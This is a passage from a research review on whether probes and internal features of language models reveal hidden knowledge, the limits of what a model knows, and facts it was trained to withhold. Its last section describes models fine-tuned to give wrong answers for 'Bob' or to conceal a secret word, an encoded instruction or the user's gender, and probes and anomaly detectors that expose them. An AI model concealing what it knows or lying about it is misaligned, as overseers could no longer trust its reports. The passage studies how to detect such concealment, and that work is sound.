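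That 53% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers selected questions where the right answer was rare, which favours any method that ignores how often an answer appears. If the 30 samples contain only two different answers, picking one at random is right half the time. On questions that the model mostly got right, the probe did worse than choosing the most common answer (89% against 99%), and it gave no overall gain for the base version of Mistral. The experiment also didn't test choosing the answer with the highest probability or P(True), so it shows only that the probe can beat the printed answer.

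### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues use a stricter test, counting knowledge as hidden only if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions.

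There were three external scores: the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe that read the hidden state for the question and answer together. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each paired with one correct and one wrong answer that the model had produced, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which questions were hard.

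One of the questions for Gemma was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
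| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight comparisons, and a tie counts as a failure. The model would have written "BMW" about three times in four, and P(True) couldn't distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones.

The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative lead was 40%, equivalent to an improvement from 50% of pairs to 70%. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so models seem better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

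On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This is fairly strong evidence that the probe measures more than likelihood. In the probe's training data, the correct answer was always the model's most likely answer, so a probe that had learned only likelihood would have ranked these unsampled answers near the bottom.

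Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. The answer with the highest probe score was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Adding missing correct answers to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but they couldn't be added outside an experiment because the model doesn't produce them.

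### A model that always says YES

The always-YES model from the start of the report shows how large a gap can arise without much hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues took 600 short arguments, made from 30 logical patterns in 20 subject areas. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of each argument and asked whether a conclusion followed, once with the valid conclusion and once with a single change that made it invalid, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right half the time. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that they had generated with fixed rules.

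A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on logical patterns left out of its training. The margin between the model's output scores for YES and NO reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. Most of what the probe could read was therefore already in the output scores. The model's answers didn't reflect this information because every margin was positive, which made every answer the same. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

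Four invented margins with about the same offset show how this happens:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.2 | YES | 1.2 | YES |
| Valid | 4.4 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.5 | YES | −0.5 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.9 | YES | −1.1 | NO |

Both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUROC is 1 before and after the subtraction, but accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

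In the real data the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap, so no constant can fix every answer. Villuri and colleagues chose the constant using 29 of the 30 logical patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

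Showing the model four solved examples had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). The examples seem to have mostly shifted the margins without improving the model's logic much. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any fixed constant could achieve, so the written reasoning probably added useful computation.

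The offset also explains much of the effect of prompt wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of that is arithmetic, since accuracy on balanced questions must approach 50% once nearly all the margins are on one side of zero. The AUROC of the margin varied much less than accuracy did, which is more informative because it indicates that rewording the question mostly shifted the margins in the same direction without changing their order.

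### Larger models

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's lead over the margin almost disappears in the larger Qwen3 models. When answering freely, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO rather than because of faulty logic.

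The probe's small lead over the model can look large if we count only the model's errors. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of 1,200 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 63% of those, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, so it was wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right. The net gain was about 22 questions.

The main figures for both the margin and the probe reflect plausibility as well as logical reasoning. When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusions without the premises, it still reached 0.817 for the smallest model. Many invalid conclusions sound less plausible, especially those with an added "not". When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. So the hidden states do contain information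 about whether the conclusion follows.

### Three diagnoses and a maze

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to find out why:

| Diagnosis | Output margin | Probe | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | Subtract a constant |
| Misaligned readout | Near chance | Ranks well | Use the hidden states |
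| No knowledge found | Near chance | Near chance | None from rereading the same run |

The always-YES model mainly has a wrong threshold, and a slight misalignment in the readout accounts for the remaining 0.076. A misaligned readout would be much better evidence of hidden knowledge than a wrong threshold, because adjusting the margin could not recover the answer.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) describe a gap of this second kind in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second was often more than 90% accurate, and the two probes disagreed in many cases, so the hidden states contained both the right answer and the wrong answer the model gave. But they measure the first probe's gain against the model's own accuracy. A model that favours option A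 whatever the question would also produce such a gain, and correcting the model's option scores might remove that gain.

One failure in the logic experiments doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" meant that it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. Subtracting a constant can't fix that, and although reversing the margin's sign would, you would need labels to know to do it.

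Villuri and colleagues used a maze task to test whether the method indicates knowledge where none exists. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to classify a proposed final position as right or wrong. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

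Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the researchers interpreted as finding no knowledge. The low probe score shows that a probe doesn't always score high when a model answers badly. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. These short-path results weaken the paper's main conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. With no plausibility clues, the probe's lead was 0.118, larger than on the logic questions, and the margin was less than half as far above chance as the probe.

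### Clues in the visible answer

These experiments restrict the answer to one word, so the text of the answer can't reveal whether it is right. Most probe studies let the model write freely. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves, and had two other language models grade it. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

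For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Under lenient marking, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the features with the hidden states didn't help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so bad answers were easy to spot by reading them.

How researchers mark answers can also create a false signal. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right one, the probe seemed to work well, with an AUROC of 0.856 on new material. But the ten features reached 0.870, because keyword overlap depends partly on length and format. More careful marking reduced the share of correct answers from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

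This doesn't show that the probes in Orgad and colleagues' experiments relied on such clues. "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" are both complete, well-formed answers. Orgad and colleagues also labeled most answers by matching text, but they checked a sample by hand and found almost all the labels accurate. Accurate labeling by this method is easier with short factual answers than with logical conclusions. A greater concern is how they located the answer words on factual questions. They used text matching when the answer was right and a language model when it was wrong. If the two procedures chose slightly different tokens, the probe could have picked up the difference.

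### Why the estimates differ so much

The 40% gap and the 0.008 gap seem to contradict each other. The wrong threshold can't explain this, because Gekhman and colleagues never used one. They compared how well each score ranked the answers to a question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. The figure comparable to theirs is the probe's relative lead over the output margin, which is about 9% for the smallest model on the logic questions, 1% for the largest, and 20% for the smallest on short maze paths.

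Model size doesn't explain the difference either. The gap on logic questions shrank as models grew, but the 40% average comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about as large as the biggest one in the logic experiments.

Differences between the tasks probably explain more. The logic prompts contain everything needed to check a conclusion, while the factual questions require the model to recall obscure names. The wrong answers in the factual study were also harder to tell from right ones. They were the model's own guesses, so they were tempting by design, and the probe had to rank them against right answers to the same question. In the logic study, many invalid conclusions were easy to recognise from their wording.

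The results also depend on what each study counts as external. The probability of writing an answer depends on its wording and length as well as its truth, so it was likely to rank answers poorly. P(True) is a fairer comparison. Gekhman and colleagues computed it from the scores for two letters, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, which makes it equivalent to an output margin. They report results for only one wording of that prompt. Since letter labels badly distorted the margin in some of the logic experiments, a prompt with YES and NO might or might not have narrowed the gap.

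Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and no experiment can test them all. The distinction between internal and external scores also becomes less clear when enough token scores are available. Qwen3-1.7B computes about 152,000 token scores from the 2,048 numbers in its final hidden state, so someone with all those scores and the final matrix could normally calculate the hidden state.

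*What do your logits know?* measures how much the output scores reveal in models that answer questions about images. Researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether a certain object was in a picture, then trained probes to identify which of eight colours the object was. A probe on the hidden states was right 85% of the time. A probe on only the scores for "yes" and "no" was right 14% of the time, barely above chance, but one that used the scores of a few dozen tokens reached 84%. When the researchers kept only the 20 highest scores for each answer, as many commercial services do, accuracy fell to 37%. Properties of other objects in the picture were harder to recover from the scores. The output can therefore contain information that the "yes" and "no" scores don't reveal.

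The factual result is better evidence than the logic results that models have knowledge their outputs don't reveal, and the strongest part of it is the answers that the model never sampled. The 40% figure is less secure because the probe learned from labelled answers and the three external scores didn't. A classifier trained on a combination of output scores might close some of the gap. The logic results support the narrower but useful conclusion that a small model's chance-level answers can come almost entirely from an offset that can be corrected with one number.

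### Baselines for a claim of hidden knowledge

A probe needs to predict correctness better than the question alone does, and half of the early-layer probes in Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's audit did not. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt and compared them with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On a set of 784 factual questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness at most three percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, which is within the variation between test runs. On two other sets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by 21 to 25 points, between two and six times Qwen's lead on the same questions. The lead was about the same for a larger Qwen model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. A finding about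 hidden knowledge in one model may therefore not hold for another. Kazei's baselines don't include output probabilities, so Llama's lead shows that its hidden states help predict correctness beyond what the question reveals, but not beyond what its output probabilities reveal.

The choice of question features to compare a probe with also matters. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so it does not explain the probe's result. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, and the wording of the task might predict success much better.

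If a probe reads an answer that the model has already written, it should be compared with a baseline that uses only the visible text. Alternatively, the probe can read the hidden states before any answer appears. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass text through the same layers several times. Among responses that hadn't stated an answer in their first 48 tokens, hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong, so the difference of 0.243 could plausibly be as small as 0.129. However, in comparisons across different questions, the hidden states didn't beat every classifier that read the visible text.

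The output scores are the most important baseline, and researchers should give them the same labelled examples as the probe. For yes-or-no questions, this means fitting a threshold to the margin before comparing accuracy. For longer answers, it means training a classifier on several kinds of output information at once. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the prompt, the answer text, its format, token scores and agreement between samples, and then measured how much hidden states added:

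| Model | Task | Gain in AUROC from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Recalling catalogue numbers | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling catalogue numbers | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.060 |

In the first task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a computer attack or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as an error if the number didn't exist. A classifier that saw only the number Qwen had written detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.983, so the hidden states could add almost nothing. The same numbers could also appear in both the training and test data, which helps a classifier that recognises them. Multiple choice left more room for improvement. Llama's gain from the hidden states on that task fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the model's full response to the baseline,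 but remained clearly above zero. Both tasks were about cybersecurity. The researchers read only one layer, chosen in advance, so a better probe might add more.

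## Can internals show where a model's knowledge ends?

The probes in the last section mostly assessed answers that the model had already written or that researchers had supplied. If hidden states also showed whether a model could answer a question before it tried, the model could decline or look the answer up instead of guessing. Such a signal would locate the model's knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it can't.

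### Before the answer and after it

When a program draws answers at random from a model's probabilities, a probe that reads only the question can't determine which answer will come out. At best, it can predict the model's chance of getting that question right, which is the same for every answer drawn. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A probe that recovered those chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70, though one that also reads the answer can do better.

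*HARISSA* (2026), which tests self-checks for models that run on a user's own device, found that the hidden state after the answer predicted correctness better than the one before it. The gap was smallest on BBH, a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, where a classifier given only the text of the question reached an AUROC of 0.74. On medical exam questions, a text-only classifier reached only 0.53, so correct answers there probably depended more on whether the model had learned the fact.

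Predicting from the question whether a model will answer correctly still works to some degree. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was an early version of this method. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. Part of such a signal may come from the question's topic, since many early-layer probes in Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's audit did no better than word counts.

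### Features that mark a name as familiar

A model might detect its knowledge boundary by recognising, or failing to recognise, the person or thing a question is about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of this kind with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of directions from a very long list:

hidden state ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

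Each d is a direction, and for any one token nearly all of the a's are zero. A direction is active when its a is above zero. Researchers try to work out what each direction represents from the text that activates it. These directions are often called features.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature they calculated

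separation = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

They did this for each of the four types and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across them. This ruled out features that detect only one type, such as obscure players. They found a feature for known entities by reversing the subtraction. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers.

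Other models show a similar signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measures how widely activations are spread in a family of Polish models. According to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up covering twelve models, this measure separated well-known Polish entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. It was much worse at predicting whether the model's answer would be correct.

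Researchers who traced the computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed that the model declines to answer by default unless it recognizes the name it is asked about. On this account, a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the model responds to a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, the features for familiar names suppress them and the model answers "Basketball".

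This mechanism could also explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated some of the familiarity features. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. In this case the model recognised the author but didn't have the fact the user asked for.

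### Changing the familiarity signal

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect refusals by adding them to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the model already refused to answer, and added ten random features as a control. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% and made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer write along the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals.

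Evidence for the opposite intervention is weaker. Adding the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it lowered the overall refusal rate only slightly. Effects were also smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The Claude experiments had similarly uneven results. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess, for Michael Batkin. Weakening them for Michael Jordan sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The proposed circuit is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

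In Gemma, adding the unknown-entity feature also reduced how much later parts of the model attended to the name, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. So when the model then refuses a question about a famous player, the intervention may have disrupted its recall as well as its assessment of what it can recall.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet their features affected whether the chat model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing recognition mechanism, which seems plausible. The mechanism had less influence on what the model reported about itself. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and adding the features shifted this only a little.

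A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, shows in a small example that familiarity doesn't imply accuracy. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering with familiarity features works on this false answer too.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts mistakes when the model does answer. The best one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, read before the answer began, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That is better than chance, but much weaker than the features that distinguish famous names from invented ones. The feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation.

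### Missing passages and scattered answers

In an earlier paper, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. They trained a linear probe to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, using 400 of each and the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the response. They also tried hinting in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable.

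The scores below are F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions a method flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model and questions | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with hint | Probe, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, search queries | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Flan-UL2, single passages | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
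| OPT-IML, multi-step questions | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

For the first two models, one added instruction recovered about as much as the probe did. The models had the information but mostly failed to act on it because nothing in the prompt indicated that they could decline to answer. However, the instruction also lowered performance on answerable questions by about 8% on average.

When the researchers removed the answerability direction from Flan-UL2's first response token, the model's own F1 fell from 50 to 31, so the model used that information. But the task was to compare a question with a passage in the prompt, and a model can do that well and still be unable to tell what it learned in training.

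Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, worked on the model's own knowledge. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group. If all ten answers are "Paris", the entropy is 0. If five are "Naples", three "Rome" and two "Berlin", it is about 1.03, using natural logarithms. The probe then learned to predict from a single hidden state whether entropy would be high or low. Training it required no answer key, and using it required no extra samples.

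The probe also worked at the end of the question, before the model answered, though slightly less well than after the answer. In one test with Llama-2-7B, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

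On familiar kinds of question, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new kinds, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than drawing ten samples. Some of their success came from recognising the format of the question. One dataset had many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could predict low entropy from the format alone.

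Later work has reduced the sampling needed to estimate semantic entropy without the probe. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) achieves the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. Like other measures of sampling agreement, both this method and the probe miss errors that the model makes every time.

### When a wrong answer looks like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether the result is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, and a model could use that association to complete a true sentence or to claim falsely that he was born there. Their example of a true sentence, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong. He taught law there but studied elsewhere, which shows how easily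 a strong association can be mistaken for a fact.

Suppose a model scores each city by adding the strength of its link to the name and how well it fits the rest of the sentence. These numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Top city | Link to name | Fit | Total | Runner-up's total | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama taught law in | Chicago | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 (Honolulu) | Yes |
| Barack Obama was born in | Chicago | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 (Honolulu) | No |
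| Brenda Johnston was born in | Portland | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 (Houston) | No |

A detector that flags answers weakly linked to the name catches the guess about Brenda Johnston, an unknown person. It passes both answers about Obama, one true and one false, because the same association produced them. The second-ranked answer is closer to the first in the false case, so a better detector might be able to use that smaller gap as a weak signal.

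To test this idea, Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 factual prompts to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from attending to the name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers:

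| Signal (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Methods that compare repeated answers also performed poorly on associated errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly argues from earlier theoretical work that misleading correlations in training data can produce consistent, confident errors that persist in larger models.

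Refusal training also worked better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. When the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of those that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate on questions that led to such errors to only 33%.

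This result follows partly from how the researchers defined the two kinds of error. They counted an error as associated if it resembled correct answers on one internal measure, so internal detectors were likely to be worse at catching such errors. They acknowledge this for attention and point out that changing the hidden states at the name and the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. That reduces the concern, but those measures aren't fully independent, since the last token gets its information about the name through attention.

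Their conclusion also seems too broad. Most of their probes read the hidden states before the answer, where a recall signal should be strong. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, which also read a proposed answer, was better than output probabilities at ranking right answers above the model's wrong guesses. A hidden state can therefore carry some information about which of several familiar answers is true. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to specific mistakes, such as substituting one number or entity for another. These features would help detect associated errors if they stayed inactive when the model used the same association correctly.

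Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. Among Llama's answers about the least popular subjects, 94% were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up almost a third of all mistakes. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a related pattern in GPT-5.4, which recalled more facts about popular entities but got a larger share of its claims about them wrong. Its precision fell from 0.69 for the least popular entities to 0.62 for the most popular, whereas DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose with popularity.

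### Checking the training data

None of these experiments checked whether a model had seen a fact in training. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so in *LUMOS*, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. They searched the data for entity names and wrote multiple-choice questions from passages that mentioned them. Some entities appeared only once. For unseen facts, they used news events from after the models' release.

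| Questions | Measure | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities seen once | Model's accuracy | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| Entities seen once | Linear probe | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Later news quiz | Model's accuracy | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| Later news quiz | Linear probe | 61% | 51% | 51% |

Ye and colleagues interpret the gap between 84% and 54% as knowledge that the smallest model encodes but fails to express. They acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%, while the probe separates correct from incorrect answers, where guessing gives about 50%. A probe can also separate them by detecting which questions the model is likely to get wrong, which would be evidence that the model encodes where its knowledge ends, but not that it holds hidden facts.

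Showing the smallest model five worked examples raised its accuracy from 54% to 63% on entities it had seen once, which is a better sign of unexpressed knowledge. On the later news quiz, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy only from 34% to 36%. The examples presumably helped the model retrieve facts it had learned, but they couldn't supply facts it had never seen.

The probe's near-chance score on unseen facts is harder to interpret. To avoid facts that might have leaked into the training data, the researchers dropped every news question that any of the three models had answered correctly in 11 open-ended attempts. Correct multiple-choice answers to the remaining questions were probably often lucky guesses, which no internal signal should be able to predict. The low score therefore doesn't show that hidden states fail to mark these questions as unfamiliar.

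*LUMOS* also asked the models to check their own answers. The last column shows how accurate the checks would have been if the model had given the same verdict every time:

| Model and questions | Answers right | Self-checks right | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, seen academic facts | 75.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% ("wrong") |
| 7 billion, later current events | 32.9% | 66.3% | 67.1% ("wrong") |
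| 32 billion, seen academic facts | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% ("right") |
| 32 billion, later current events | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% ("wrong") |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the largest model can judge its own answers on material it has seen but loses this ability on unseen material. By their own account, they didn't adjust for the proportions of right and wrong answers, so the drop in accuracy on unseen material is weak evidence about self-knowledge. On the seen facts, always saying "right" would have been almost as accurate as the model's judgments. They also describe the smallest model as overconfident, although its figures fit a model that calls nearly all its answers wrong.

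Asking the models to reason in writing didn't help on the unseen facts. The average probability that the smallest model assigned to answers on the news quiz rose from 28% to 53%, while its accuracy fell from 34% to 32%. All these results come from one family of models, and the search for exact names could have missed facts that the training data expressed in other words.

### Which errors the signal catches

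An internal signal of where a model's knowledge ends works best on names that the model doesn't recognise, passages that lack the answer, and guesses that change from one sample to the next. It does much worse when the model recognises the subject but retrieves the wrong fact about it. It probably also does much worse on widespread misconceptions and facts that changed after training, since the model would recognise the subject in both cases.

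The signal could still prevent many mistakes. Llama was wrong on 71% of Cheang and colleagues' prompts. A filter that caught every unassociated error and passed everything else would reduce this to 29%, but all the remaining errors would be associated ones. The researchers also recommend checking answers against outside sources, which makes most sense for popular subjects, where familiarity is the least useful guide.

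## Can internals expose what a model was trained or told to withhold?

Researchers need only the right answer to test whether a probe can spot an honest mistake, but to test whether it can spot a lie, they must also show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it is lying. But the training may have changed what the model believes, or taught it to write "green" after certain questions without representing anything about the sky. The model gives the same answer in each case, so if a lie detector doesn't flag it, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the detector missed a lie.

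### Models that make mistakes for Bob

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks in 2023, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make errors only when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model accepts 37 + 15 = 52 for Alice and 37 + 15 = 62 for Bob.

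The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured success as

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Scores for identifying the truth have a floor of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling of 0.87, from a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

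Probes on later layers were less reliable than those on middle layers because they sometimes followed Bob's errors. Someone auditing an untrusted model couldn't choose the layer by checking which one worked for Bob. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. Label-free methods did worse. CCS and a version of PCA each recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36%, respectively, when trained on all the questions.

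The researchers also tried anomaly detection, which flags unusual processing without trying to recover the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs for a new question differed from these. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Some of this separation probably reflects the name in the prompt and not the false answer, because these versions still scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on three tasks where the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice.

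Experiments with quirky models are good evidence that a probe can recover an answer that a model was trained not to give. But these models are a poor imitation of lying, because in some of the prompts the question is whether Bob "thinks that" a city is a capital, and a model that correctly predicts Bob's mistake has answered truthfully.

### Three secrets

A model that uses a fact while denying that it knows it comes closer to real concealment. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internals. In October 2025, a larger group extended the work to three secrets, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) describe in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*:

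| Secret | Model | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | Gives hints about the word |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Follows it, for example by replying in Polish |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Fits its advice to a man or a woman |

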